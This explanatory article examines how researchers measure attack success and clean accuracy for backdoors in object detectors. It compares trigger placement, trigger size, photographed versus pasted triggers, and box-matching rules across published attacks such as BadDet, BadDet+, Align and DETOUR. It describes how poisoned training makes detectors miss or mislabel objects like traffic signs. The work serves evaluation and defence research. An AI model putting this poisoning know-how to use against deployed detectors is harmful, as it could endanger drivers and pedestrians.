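# Measuring attack success and clean performance for backdoors in object detectors

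## What a detector reports and what a backdoor changes

An object detector is a machine-learning model that reports which objects an image contains and where they are. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and medical image analysis rely on such models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a detector during training. The detector works normally until a pattern or object chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in the image. It then misses objects, mislabels them or reports objects that are not there. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of attack from image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, to object detectors.

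Two figures usually describe a backdoor attack on an object detector. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked units (objects, images or video frames) on which the detector did what the attacker wanted. The mean average precision (mAP) on clean images, meaning images without the trigger, measures how well the detector still finds and classifies objects. The attacker wants both to be high, since users are unlikely to deploy a detector that performs badly on clean images. The evaluator has to compute both figures from the model's output, which is a list of scored boxes.

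### The list of boxes

Each prediction in the list consists of a class such as "car", a rectangular box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The number of predictions varies by image and can be zero. The user sets a confidence threshold and ignores every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a "car" at 0.51 counts as a detection and a "car" at 0.49 is ignored, although the two outputs are nearly identical.

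A detector generates many more boxes than the user sees. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they arise in the two main designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object of any kind, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and class scores directly, densely across the image. Both designs produce clusters of near-identical boxes around each object, which are then thinned out by non-maximum suppression.

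*End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the procedure for the scored boxes of a single class. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring box and discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, for example 30%. It then repeats this on the remaining boxes until it has kept or discarded every one. In a face-detection exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this reduces 60 boxes to 2, one on each face.

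Because the procedure handles one class at a time, it keeps both a "car" box and a "person" box even if they are in almost the same place. Running it over all classes at once would remove the weaker one. Many detectors also score each class independently, so a high score for "person" does not lower the score for "car". Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) give FCOS, YOLO and DINO as examples in *BadDet+*. They also found that backdoored detectors often report the same object twice, once under its own class and once under the attacker's.

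Most detectors built on convolutional networks still need the clean-up, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), but YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family do without it because they learn to produce a single box per object. Double labels can occur in these detectors too, as Dunnett and colleagues saw in backdoored models of DINO, a member of the DETR family.

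### When a box counts as a hit

To decide whether a predicted box has found a particular object, evaluators compare it with the true box, which a human annotator usually drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share a region 80 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared region shrinks to 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels, the combined area grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47.

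The Pascal VOC challenge, an annual competition that ended in 2012 and whose images backdoor researchers still use, required an IoU above 0.5. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes the rule, and 0.5 remains the common cut-off. It is stricter than it sounds, since the box in the example fails even though it is exactly the right size and is off by only a fifth of its width and a fifth of its height.

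Once the evaluator has fixed a cut-off, a prediction is a true positive if it sufficiently overlaps a true object of the same class that no earlier prediction has matched. Any other prediction is a false positive, whether its box is in the wrong place, its class is wrong or it duplicates an earlier match. A false negative is a true object that no prediction matched.

Repeated detections of an object count as errors because each true box can match only one prediction. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) gives the usual rule, which takes predictions in descending order of confidence and accepts each one only if the true box it overlaps most is still unmatched. Five detections of one object therefore count as one true positive and four false positives, as Everingham and colleagues state.

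Classifier evaluations have a further category, the true negative, which has no clear meaning here. Nobody labels the patches of road and sky where a detector rightly reports nothing, so there is no sensible way to count them. For that reason, *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) calls plain accuracy uninformative for detection. Evaluators use two ratios instead:

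Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more predictions, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) spares the evaluator the choice of a confidence threshold. The evaluator ranks all predictions for one class by confidence, across the whole test set, and works out precision and recall after each one. AP is the area under the resulting curve. *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026) writes it as a sum:

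AP = Σ (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) × pₖ

Here pₖ and rₖ are the precision and recall after the k-th prediction. Only a prediction that raises recall adds anything, and it adds more if few false positives rank above it. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector makes five "car" predictions:

| Rank | Score | Result | Precision | Recall | Added to AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
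| 2 | 0.90 | false positive | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | true positive | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.1667 |
| 4 | 0.60 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.30 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |

AP is 0.604. The detector misses the fourth car, which caps AP at 0.75, and the false positive at rank 2 accounts for the rest of the loss. The false positive at rank 5 does not lower AP, because no true positive comes after it. AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If every score in the table were halved, AP would still be 0.604, but a user with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would see no cars.

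Implementations differ in the details. Up to 2009, the VOC organisers read the curve at eleven fixed recall values and, for each value, took the highest precision at that recall or above. The same five predictions score 0.614 under that rule. From 2010, the organisers used every data point.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. VOC has 20 classes, and COCO, the other standard dataset, has 80. Two versions of mAP are common. The first, mAP at IoU 0.5, uses the single cut-off described above. The second averages mAP over ten cut-offs, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The box with an IoU of 0.67 passes at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails at the other six.

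Backdoor papers use both versions of mAP. Chan and colleagues use IoU 0.5, and their backdoored Faster R-CNN detectors score between 35.3% and 38.6% on clean COCO images. Dunnett and colleagues average over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 and report 35.0% for a Faster R-CNN backdoored with one of the BadDet attacks. Stricter cut-offs nearly always lower the average, so the detector in the later work is almost certainly better, despite the similar score. The name mAP can also mislead because the cell-counting paper, which has only one class, uses it for an average over images.

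### The four goals

Chan and colleagues plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the training images (10% to 30% in their main experiments) and changing those images' labels to suit the attack. They define four attack goals.

- **Generation attack.** The trigger makes the detector report an object of the attacker's chosen class, the target class, where no such object exists. A phantom "person" on a motorway could make a self-driving car brake.
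- **Regional misclassification attack.** The detector gives the object at the trigger the target class, and the box stays where it was.
- **Global misclassification attack.** A single trigger, by default in the top-left corner of the image, gives every object in the picture the target class.
- **Disappearance attack.** The detector misses the object that carries the trigger. Chan and colleagues tried this on objects of one target class, and later researchers extended it to objects of any class.

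Measured against the true labels, a successful generation attack produces a false positive, and a successful disappearance attack produces a false negative. A misclassification attack should produce both, because the detector no longer reports the object's true class and reports a wrong one instead. But if the detector adds a "person" detection to a car and keeps the "car" detection, it produces only the false positive.

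Dunnett and colleagues point out that disappearance is closely related to misclassification. Most detectors treat "background" as a class, explicitly or in effect, so an attacker who makes an object vanish has in a sense relabelled it as background. Both attacks must remove the original label, but they differ in the label the attacker wants in its place.

Unlike the other attacks, generation involves no real object, so there is no annotator's box to score against, and Chan and colleagues had to supply one. In their experiments the trigger measures 9 by 9 pixels, and the detector should report a "person" in a box 30 pixels wide and 60 high, centred on the trigger.

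Other researchers have since added to the list. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses six goals: misclassification, disappearance and generation, each with and without a target class. Wang and colleagues study scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disrupts detections across the whole image.

### Why the classifier's success rate does not carry over

For image classifiers the success rate takes one line to define. The version in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) starts from test images that do not belong to the target class, adds the trigger to each, and computes:

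ASR = triggered images that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered images

If the model assigns 190 of 200 such images to the target class, the ASR is 95%, with little ambiguity. Each image gets exactly one label, so the target label necessarily replaces the true one. The numerator and denominator both count images. Position doesn't matter, and the model outputs the top-scoring label however low its score.

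A detector outputs a set of boxes for a triggered image, so an evaluator cannot measure attack success by comparing a single output label with the target label. The evaluator has to decide which box belongs to which object, how much overlap is enough and how high the score must be. The evaluator also has to decide whether the attack succeeded if the target label appears alongside the true one. Unlike a classifier, which always returns some label, a detector can return nothing, so objects that a poor detector would have missed anyway can look as if the attack made them disappear.

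*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, extends the definition of attack success rate from classifiers to detectors, as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the desired misbehaviour occurs. This is reasonable as a general idea but too imprecise to use as a measurement. If one image holds nine pedestrians, each with a trigger, and five of them vanish from the output, the survey's wording would allow this to be counted as one success, no success, or five successes out of nine.

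Part of this problem also arises with ordinary detectors. *Sources of performance variability in deep learning-based polyp detection* lists three decisions that go into scoring a detector: how to judge that a prediction has hit an object, how to settle ambiguous cases such as two predictions on one object, and which metric to compute from the matches. That study could ignore the ambiguous cases because images with several polyps are rare. Anyone evaluating misclassification attacks has to handle them, because a backdoored detector often puts two labels on one object. Chan and colleagues therefore wrote new success-rate definitions for their attacks instead of using the one for classifiers.

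### A scene to score

An invented scene with a person (A), a car (B) and a dog (C) illustrates these decisions. An evaluator runs a backdoored detector on the clean image, then puts a trigger on each object and runs the detector again. The target class is "person". Each IoU compares the predicted box with the true box of the object in that row.

| True object | Output on the clean image | Output with triggers |
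|---|---|---|
| Person A | "person", score 0.92 | "person", score 0.48, IoU 0.62 |
| Car B | "car", score 0.81 | "car", score 0.55, IoU 0.85; "person", score 0.70, IoU 0.80 |
| Dog C | nothing | nothing |

The score for A has fallen by almost half, but the detector still draws a box around it, and its correct label was already "person". B now has both its own label and the attacker's. The detector missed C even before anyone added a trigger. How many of the three attacks succeeded if the attacker wanted the objects to disappear, and how many if the attacker wanted the detector to call them all "person"?

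## Preparing the triggered test images

Published evaluations differ in which objects get a trigger, and few would have put one on all three, as the evaluator in that scene did. To test a regional misclassification attack with "person" as the target class, Chan and colleagues would have put triggers on only the car and the dog, because the person already has the attacker's label. To test disappearance, they would have put one on only the person, because that attack targets a single class. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, would have skipped the dog, which the detector had already missed.

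### Which objects get a trigger

Cheng and colleagues build their disappearance attack, which later papers call Align, by scattering triggers over the background of the training images. The detector learns to treat the trigger as background, so it can miss an object that carries the trigger, whatever the object's class. At test time, they place the trigger at the centre of an object only if the object's box is at least five times as wide and five times as high as the trigger. The same detector must also have found the object in the clean image, with the right class and an IoU above 0.5.

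The first condition keeps the evaluator from counting an object as vanished when the trigger has just covered it up. The largest trigger it allows covers a fifth of the box's width and a fifth of its height, or 4% of its area. The second condition removes objects like dog C. It can't by itself rule out objects that vanish only because a patch has disturbed the picture, though Cheng and colleagues say it does. An object that barely cleared the confidence threshold on the clean image may drop below it when any patch is added, even if the detector has no backdoor. To find out how often that happens, the evaluator has to run a clean detector on the same triggered images.

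The test counts only objects that are large enough for the trigger and that the detector finds on the clean image. A 30-pixel trigger, which Cheng and colleagues use by default when they vary other settings, requires an object at least 150 pixels wide and 150 pixels high. Together, the two conditions exclude most distant or half-hidden objects from the denominator, so the score mostly describes large objects in plain view. It also covers a different set of objects for each detector, since no two detectors find exactly the same objects on the clean images. An evaluator who wants to compare two attacks could keep only the objects that both detectors find.

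For generation attacks, the tester selects a location in the image instead of an object. Chan and colleagues put the trigger at a random point, which may be on a real object. Cheng and colleagues use only regions where the same detector detects nothing in the clean image, so that they don't mistake an existing detection for one caused by the trigger.

### All at once or one per copy

Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every eligible object in an image. Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the image for each eligible object and place a single trigger in each copy. For a street scene with eight eligible cars, the first method produces one test image with eight triggers, and the second produces eight test images with one trigger each.

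With one trigger per copy, the evaluator knows which trigger caused an effect. This is harder to determine with eight triggers in one image, because parked cars overlap, so the trigger on one car can lie inside the box of the next, and neighbouring triggers might reinforce each other or interfere. Each copy also leaves seven cars untouched, which lets the evaluator check whether the attack affects objects without a trigger. However, this method requires eight runs of the detector instead of one, and it does not measure how the attack performs in crowded scenes, such as a group of people who all wear the trigger.

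Using one triggered object per test image may favour some attacks over others. Dunnett and colleagues trained both BadDet+ and their own version of BadDet with exactly one triggered object in each poisoned image, while UBA, an earlier disappearance attack they used for comparison, can have several. Their test images therefore resemble BadDet+'s training images more than UBA's. Their version of BadDet also differs from Chan and colleagues' original, which had several triggers per training image. A second run with all the triggers in place would show whether these differences affect the scores.

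### How large the trigger is

In Chan and colleagues' main BadDet experiments, trigger size depends only on the attack goal: 9 by 9 pixels for generation, 29 by 29 for regional misclassification and disappearance, and 49 by 49 for global misclassification. Dunnett and colleagues describe BadDet's triggers as scaled to the object, which does not match these figures. A trigger of fixed size covers most of a small object but very little of a large one.

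Dunnett and colleagues scale the trigger to 10% of the object's shortest side. They discard the trigger if the result is less than 4 pixels and clip it to 24 pixels if the result is more than 24. The table compares their rule with a fixed 29-pixel trigger for objects of different sizes.

| Object's shortest side | 10% of that side | Trigger under the BadDet+ rule | Share of the side | Share with a fixed 29-pixel trigger |
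|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 3 pixels | none | – | 97% |
| 40 pixels | 4 pixels | 4 pixels | 10% | 73% |
| 120 pixels | 12 pixels | 12 pixels | 10% | 24% |
| 240 pixels | 24 pixels | 24 pixels | 10% | 12% |
| 480 pixels | 48 pixels | 24 pixels | 5% | 6% |

Scaling the trigger with the object is more realistic when the trigger represents something attached to it, because a sticker on a road sign covers the same share of the sign whether the camera is near or far. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) introduces a variable-size trigger for this reason. The BadDet+ rule sets an upper limit on trigger size, so on very large objects the trigger stops matching a real sticker, which would keep growing with the object in the image.

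The lower limit matters more. An object whose shortest side is under 40 pixels gets no trigger and is left out of the test. For a car approaching a stop sign, this excludes the early part of the approach, when the sign is small in the image and the sticker is only two or three pixels wide. The detector may well identify the sign correctly at that stage, which would be a failed attack in practice, but the test does not count it.

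Small objects can greatly affect the measured attack success rate. With Faster R-CNN, Chan and colleagues report a success rate of 88.2% for regional misclassification on VOC2007 but only 62.8% on COCO. They attribute the gap to COCO's many small objects, which the backdoored detector fails to detect. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained BadDet on COCO with a Faster R-CNN detector, its success rate was 99.48%. The size rule can't explain all of that difference, since the trigger pattern, its position and the training setup also changed, but it does remove the small objects on which the original attack did worst.

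To isolate the effect of trigger size, an evaluator has to keep the same trained detector and change only the size of the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues did this with Align, an attack whose training images carry triggers of one fixed size. They scored it with a trigger of that same size on every object, which is Align's usual test, and then with triggers scaled to each object. They also trained a variant, Align Random, with background triggers of random sizes.

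| Detector | Align, fixed trigger | Align, scaled trigger | Align Random, fixed trigger | Align Random, scaled trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.81% | 38.23% | 61.63% | 61.93% |
| FCOS | 55.98% | 33.35% | 53.05% | 55.23% |
| DINO | 50.66% | 32.15% | 78.23% | 79.92% |

Align loses more than a third of its successes on each detector when the triggers are scaled. The detector may have learned to react to the trigger at only one size, or the fixed trigger may have covered more of the small objects, so that the detector missed them without any help from the backdoor. The first explanation is more likely. If covering the objects were the main cause, the variant, Align Random, should also do better with fixed triggers, but it does slightly worse.

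A size comparison can't reveal this weakness if the detector is retrained for each trigger size. Cheng and colleagues tried triggers of different sizes and found that Align's success hardly changed, at 99.5% with 30-pixel triggers and 97.9% with 10-pixel ones. But as Dunnett and colleagues describe the method, the test trigger is always the same size as the training trigger. The results therefore show that an attacker can plant the backdoor with either size, but not that a detector trained on one size reacts to another. The two figures also cover different objects, because the five-times rule allows 10-pixel triggers on objects as small as 50 pixels.

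Liu and colleagues varied the size more finely. They trained a DETR detector with a 50-pixel trigger in the image's top-left corner and resized the trigger at test time, from 10 to 100 pixels. When the trigger replaced the pixels underneath, success was 87% at the trained size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. When they added the trigger's values to the image instead, success was 76% at the trained size, about 30% at 100 pixels and about 20% at 10 pixels. Replacement was therefore 11 points more successful at 50 pixels but less successful at 10, a reversal that a test at either size alone would have missed.

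### Where the trigger sits

Chan and colleagues place the trigger in the top-left corner of the object's box for regional misclassification and disappearance attacks. This is easy to automate but physically odd, because the corner of a box around a person or a round sign usually contains background. Cheng and colleagues place the trigger at the centre of the box, which is likely to lie on the object.

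Chan and colleagues also randomised the trigger's position in both the training and test images, and the results barely changed. Regional misclassification went from 88.2% to 88.3%, disappearance from 67.3% to 67.8% and global misclassification from 61.5% to 58.9%. They concluded that the trigger's location does not influence the attack, but they showed only that an attacker can train a detector to ignore position. Their experiment leaves open how a detector trained with the trigger in one place reacts when it appears somewhere else.

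Liu and colleagues measured exactly that. They slide the trigger across the image in steps of 50 pixels, work out the attack success rate at each position and take the mean:

Position-averaged score = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) ÷ n

In one experiment, the images measure 640 by 640 pixels, so a 50-pixel trigger fits in 12 positions across and 12 down, or 144 in all. One baseline, named after BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, is trained with the trigger always in the top-left corner. Its global misclassification attack succeeds 85.23% of the time with the trigger in that corner, but 4.45% of the time on average across all 144 positions. Excluding the trained corner, the average is about 3.9%.

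DETOUR, Liu and colleagues' attack, trains with the trigger at many positions and sizes. It scores 84.72% with the trigger in the corner and 82.60% across the image. Over all six of their attack goals, the BadNets baseline averages 94.37% in the corner test and DETOUR averages 94.16%, so that test alone would make the two attacks look equal. When the scores are also averaged over trigger positions, BadNets gets 20.54% and DETOUR gets 91.35%.

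The average hides how attack success varies with the trigger's position. In a preliminary experiment, a detector trained with one trigger position averaged 5.9% over the whole image but about 83% within a patch of 80 by 80 pixels around the trained corner. An attack that worked about 6% of the time everywhere would have nearly the same average but would be a very different threat. Liu and colleagues print heat maps that distinguish the two cases. A uniform grid also gives a patch of sky as much weight as the road ahead, though an attacker can't put a trigger in the sky. If the attacker can choose the position, the success rate at the best position may matter more than the average.

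Attacks on individual objects require a choice of where to put the trigger on the object. Dunnett and colleagues trained separate traffic-sign detectors with the trigger high on the sign, low on it, or in both places, tested each with matching triggers, and averaged the three results. They then trained and tested another detector with random positions. On FCOS, the disappearance rate fell from 93.77% with fixed positions to 83.68% with random ones for BadDet+, and from 61.91% to 32.79% for UBA. Since training and test positions changed together, these drops measure how much harder it is to learn a backdoor that works at any position. On COCO, they put every trigger at the centre of the box because they considered random placement impractical among so many objects.

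### Pasted or photographed

A pasted trigger is sharp, faces the viewer squarely and is unaffected by the light in the scene, whereas a real one may look blurred, tilted or partly shadowed in a photograph. Testing on more varied pictures does not remove this difference. Cheng and colleagues trained an Align detector on COCO, tested it on the driving images in BDD100K and got 97.5% for disappearance. This shows that the backdoor works in new scenes, but the trigger was still the same digital patch. DETOUR comes a little closer to a physical test because its trigger is a real mug that Liu and colleagues photographed from several angles, but they then pasted those photographs into COCO images.

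Dunnett and colleagues made the comparison with real triggers. They trained detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset with a blue square pasted onto the signs, and tested them first on unseen Mapillary images with pasted squares. They then tested the same detectors on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset, in which the camera recorded the trigger on the sign. These are the results for disappearance with BadDet+:

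| Detector | Fixed-position training, pasted | Fixed-position training, photographed | Random-position training, pasted | Random-position training, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77% | 59.59% | 83.68% | 62.25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90% | 61.95% | 89.38% | 63.20% |
| DINO | 97.75% | 85.16% | 92.31% | 76.75% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95% | 65.56% | 87.08% | 68.80% |

Every score is lower with photographed triggers than with pasted ones. Training with fixed trigger positions scores higher than training with random positions on all four detectors when the triggers are pasted, but lower on three of the four when they are photographed. An evaluator who used only pasted triggers would therefore usually misjudge which version is more dangerous.

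The signs and scenes changed along with the trigger, so the 34-point drop on FCOS can't be attributed to the trigger alone. The photographed signs seem easy to detect. A Faster R-CNN detector on which the UBA attack had mostly failed missed only 0.53% of them, compared with 4.04% of the pasted ones. Easily detected signs may also be harder to erase, which could account for part of the drop. Pasting the digital trigger onto photographs of the same signs without the real trigger would separate the trigger's effect from that of the signs and scenes.

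Misclassification attacks lose less of their effect than disappearance attacks when the trigger is real and photographed, at least as measured by the usual success rate. On Faster R-CNN with fixed positions, the retrained BadDet's success rate falls only from 95.74% to 94.06%. That measure is lenient, since the detector also reported 99.01% of those photographed signs under their true class. With BadDet+ on FCOS, the real trigger still adds the attacker's label in most cases but is much worse at removing the original one. The success rate falls from 96.41% to 85.16%, while the share of signs that keep their true label rises from 6.75% to 44.41%.

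The photographed signs come from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They filmed traffic signs and vehicles, with physical triggers in the scene, from moving cars and drones. Clips on their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show stop, give-way and speed-limit signs that the detector no longer detects. They found that the usual poisoning method, which puts digital triggers in the training images, works on classifiers but does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, whereas their own method, MORPHING, does.

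Dunnett and colleagues' results support this for disappearance but complicate it for misclassification. UBA, which poisons the training data digitally, makes only 15.37% of photographed signs disappear on FCOS. But the retrained BadDet also uses digital poisoning, and its misclassification success rate on photographs is higher than MORPHING's on all four detectors. MORPHING does better on photographs than on pasted triggers (76.71% against 59.98% on FCOS), so testing with pasted triggers does not always overstate an attack's success. For disappearance, MORPHING's success rate on photographs is only 15.22% on FCOS, in a version that Dunnett and colleagues adapted to cover objects of any class.

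Physical triggers can also work very well. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) uses ordinary clothes such as T-shirts and hats to make the detector miss people near them, and reports success at or close to 100% in most of its videos. The dataset has about 11,800 images and frames, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. Still, a T-shirt is a much larger trigger than a small square on a road sign, which may explain part of the difference from the traffic-sign results.

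A practical drawback of photographs is that the evaluator can't change the trigger afterwards. The Physical Traffic Sign Dataset has triggers high on the sign, low on it or in both places, but none in random positions. Dunnett and colleagues also had to use a blue square throughout because of the dataset. When they tried other colours on FCOS in tests with pasted triggers, disappearance rose from 83.68% with blue to 96.27% with green or yellow. That 12.6-point difference is larger than the 10 points the same attack lost when the trigger's position became random, although they call the effect of the trigger's appearance minimal.

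## Matching predicted boxes to attacked objects

A person looking at the invented scene can see that the "car" box with an IoU of 0.85 belongs to car B, but an evaluation over thousands of images needs a fixed rule for linking boxes to objects. Most published rules follow the same steps:

1. Discard every predicted box that scores below the confidence threshold.
2. Choose a reference box for the attacked object, usually the true box that the annotator drew.
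3. Compute the IoU between the reference box and each remaining prediction, and keep the predictions above a cut-off.
4. Check the classes of those predictions against the success condition for the attack goal.

Chan and colleagues set both the confidence threshold and the IoU cut-off at 0.5. These are their success conditions:

| Goal | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Generation | a box of the target class appears at the trigger, scores above 0.5 and has an IoU above 0.5 with the box the attacker intended |
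| Regional misclassification | the trigger gives an object of another class a target-class box that scores above 0.5 and has an IoU above 0.5 |
| Global misclassification | the same happens to an object anywhere in the image, because of one trigger in the corner |
| Disappearance | an object of the target class loses its box, or the box's score drops from above 0.5 to below 0.5 |

If the target class is "person", the regional misclassification of car B succeeds because its "person" box scores 0.70 and has an IoU of 0.80. The "car" box beside it does not affect the result under this rule. Person A counts as a successful disappearance because the score fell from 0.92 to 0.48, although the detector still outputs a "person" box in roughly the right place.

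### The reference box

Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *AnywhereDoor*, use the detector's own output on the clean image as the reference instead of the annotator's box. Their attack plants many backdoors in one detector, so the attacker can choose at test time whether to remove, relabel or invent objects. To evaluate it, they run the detector on each image with and without the trigger, discard boxes that score below 0.3, and compare the two sets of boxes at an IoU cut-off of 0.5. An object that the detector missed on the clean image, like dog C, has no reference box and is left out of the test.

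This method measures the change that the trigger causes, but small errors in the two predictions can add up. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the left on the clean image and 20 pixels too far to the right on the triggered image. Each prediction has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box, so an evaluator who uses the true box as the reference counts the object as detected both times. But the two predictions have an IoU of only 0.43 with each other, so the object counts as having disappeared if the clean prediction is the reference.

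Attack scoring also tends to be looser than mAP, in which a prediction can match only one true box. Lu and colleagues' published algorithm for targeted misclassification, where the attacker chooses the new class, counts an attack on an object as successful if any box of that class overlaps the object enough, even if the box has already counted for another object.

Suppose two parked cars have reference boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 40 pixels to the right of the other. If the detector replaces both with a single "person" box midway between them, that box has an IoU of 0.67 with each car's box. The algorithm counts two successes, whereas one-to-one matching would count one. In a disappearance test, letting one box match several objects can hide a success. If the detector misses one of two people standing close together, the other person's box may overlap both reference boxes enough for the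 evaluator to count both people as detected.

### How the IoU cut-off moves the score

A disappearance attack succeeds when no box overlaps the object enough, so raising the overlap cut-off on the same detector output can turn failures into successes but never successes into failures. The effect is reversed for misclassification attacks, which succeed when a box with the attacker's label overlaps the object enough.

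For a predicted box of the right size that sits d pixels to one side of a 100 by 100 true box, the IoU has a simple form:

IoU = (100 − d) × 100 ÷ ((100 + d) × 100) = (100 − d) ÷ (100 + d)

For example, a 40-pixel shift gives 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. The table shows whether the box counts as a match at three cut-offs.

| Sideways shift | IoU | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
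| 10 pixels | 0.82 | match | match | match |
| 20 pixels | 0.67 | match | match | no match |
| 40 pixels | 0.43 | match | no match | no match |
| 60 pixels | 0.25 | no match | no match | no match |

If this is the only box near the object, "no match" means that a disappearance attack has succeeded when the box carries the object's true label, or that a misclassification attack has failed when it carries the attacker's label. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the result changes when the shift reaches a third of the object's width.

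A box 40 pixels off still covers 60% of the object. A self-driving car that brakes for any obstacle in its path would probably brake for this one, so saying the object "disappeared" overstates the attack's effect. A cut-off of 0.75, which is strict in an ordinary test of a detector, makes it easier for a disappearance attack to count as successful.

Person A's box has an IoU of 0.62 and a confidence score of 0.48. A confidence threshold of 0.5 removes it before matching, but the threshold of 0.3 that Lu and colleagues use keeps it, and the result then depends on the IoU cut-off. A counts as detected at a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.6, but as disappeared at 0.65. If the same box were labelled "car" and the attacker wanted that label, the misclassification would succeed at 0.5 and 0.6 and fail at 0.65.

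A score is therefore hard to interpret without its cut-off. Liu and colleagues write the cut-off as τ in the success conditions for all six of their attack goals but don't give its value there. The reader can't tell from those conditions how far a box can be from its object before the object counts as undetected.

Dunnett and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters for BadDet+ by raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, on COCO and on traffic signs with fixed and random trigger positions. The success rate and the share of objects still detected under their true class were both stable up to about 0.8, then fell.

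The sweep covers the misclassification version of BadDet+ and suggests that boxes with the attacker's label mostly fit their objects closely, as they should when an attack changes only the label. The fall above 0.8 is expected because both figures require an overlapping box. For disappearance, the success rate on the same predictions could only rise or stay level as the cut-off rose, so the sweep can't show that disappearance scores are equally stable.

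Attacks that produce badly placed boxes are likely to be more sensitive to the IoU cut-off. For example, UBA gives triggered objects boxes of zero width and height in the training data. Dunnett and colleagues found that the resulting detectors often report phantom boxes near the objects that should have vanished. If such a box has the object's true label and an IoU of 0.45 with the object's true box, the attack counts as a success at a cut-off of 0.5 but as a failure at 0.4. Cut-offs below 0.5 would be worth testing for such attacks, since the BadDet+ sweep starts at 0.5.

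### Whether the class has to match

Suppose car B had lost its "car" box in the triggered image and kept only the "person" box. Whether the car counts as having disappeared depends on which boxes the evaluator considers. In class-aware matching, the evaluator considers only boxes of the object's own class, finds none, and records a disappearance. In class-agnostic matching, the evaluator considers boxes of every class, finds the "person" box, and records the car as still detected.

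Lu and colleagues use class-aware matching for targeted removal, in which the attacker picks one class to remove. For each box of that class in the clean image, their algorithm counts the removal as successful unless the triggered image has a box of the same class that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. A car relabelled as a person therefore counts as removed.

This could matter more for AnywhereDoor than for most attacks, because the same detector also contains misclassification backdoors. If a removal trigger set off one of those by mistake, the removal score would go up. Targeted removal scores 86.2% on VOC with Faster R-CNN, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the objects vanished and how many changed class.

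Dunnett and colleagues also count a disappearance whenever the detector no longer reports the object's original class. BadDet+ training adds a penalty for predicting that class on triggered objects, so the measure closely matches what the attack optimises. The rest of the training should push the detector towards reporting nothing, so it may rarely relabel objects instead. A class-agnostic count would test this, and would be especially useful for traffic signs, where the detector can easily confuse one kind with another.

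By contrast, Liu and colleagues use class-agnostic matching for disappearance. An object counts as detected if any predicted box overlaps it enough, whatever the box's label. They score whole images, so one detected object makes the attack on that image a failure. Under their rule, the relabelled car B counts as a failed disappearance.

In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attack detectors for thermal infrared cameras, using an electrically heated sign as a physical trigger. They try to make the detector miss cars or label them "person". They count a misclassification when a "person" box has an IoU with the car's true box at or above the cut-off, and a disappearance when the IoU is below the cut-off, whatever the box's class. If the detector relabels a car "truck" but the box stays in place, the attack therefore counts as neither.

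Their disappearance formula compares the true box with a single prediction, although a detector can return many. Any box on the other side of the image would satisfy the literal formula, even if another box still matched the object. The sensible reading is that every prediction must fall below the cut-off, but anyone who reimplements the formula has to add that condition.

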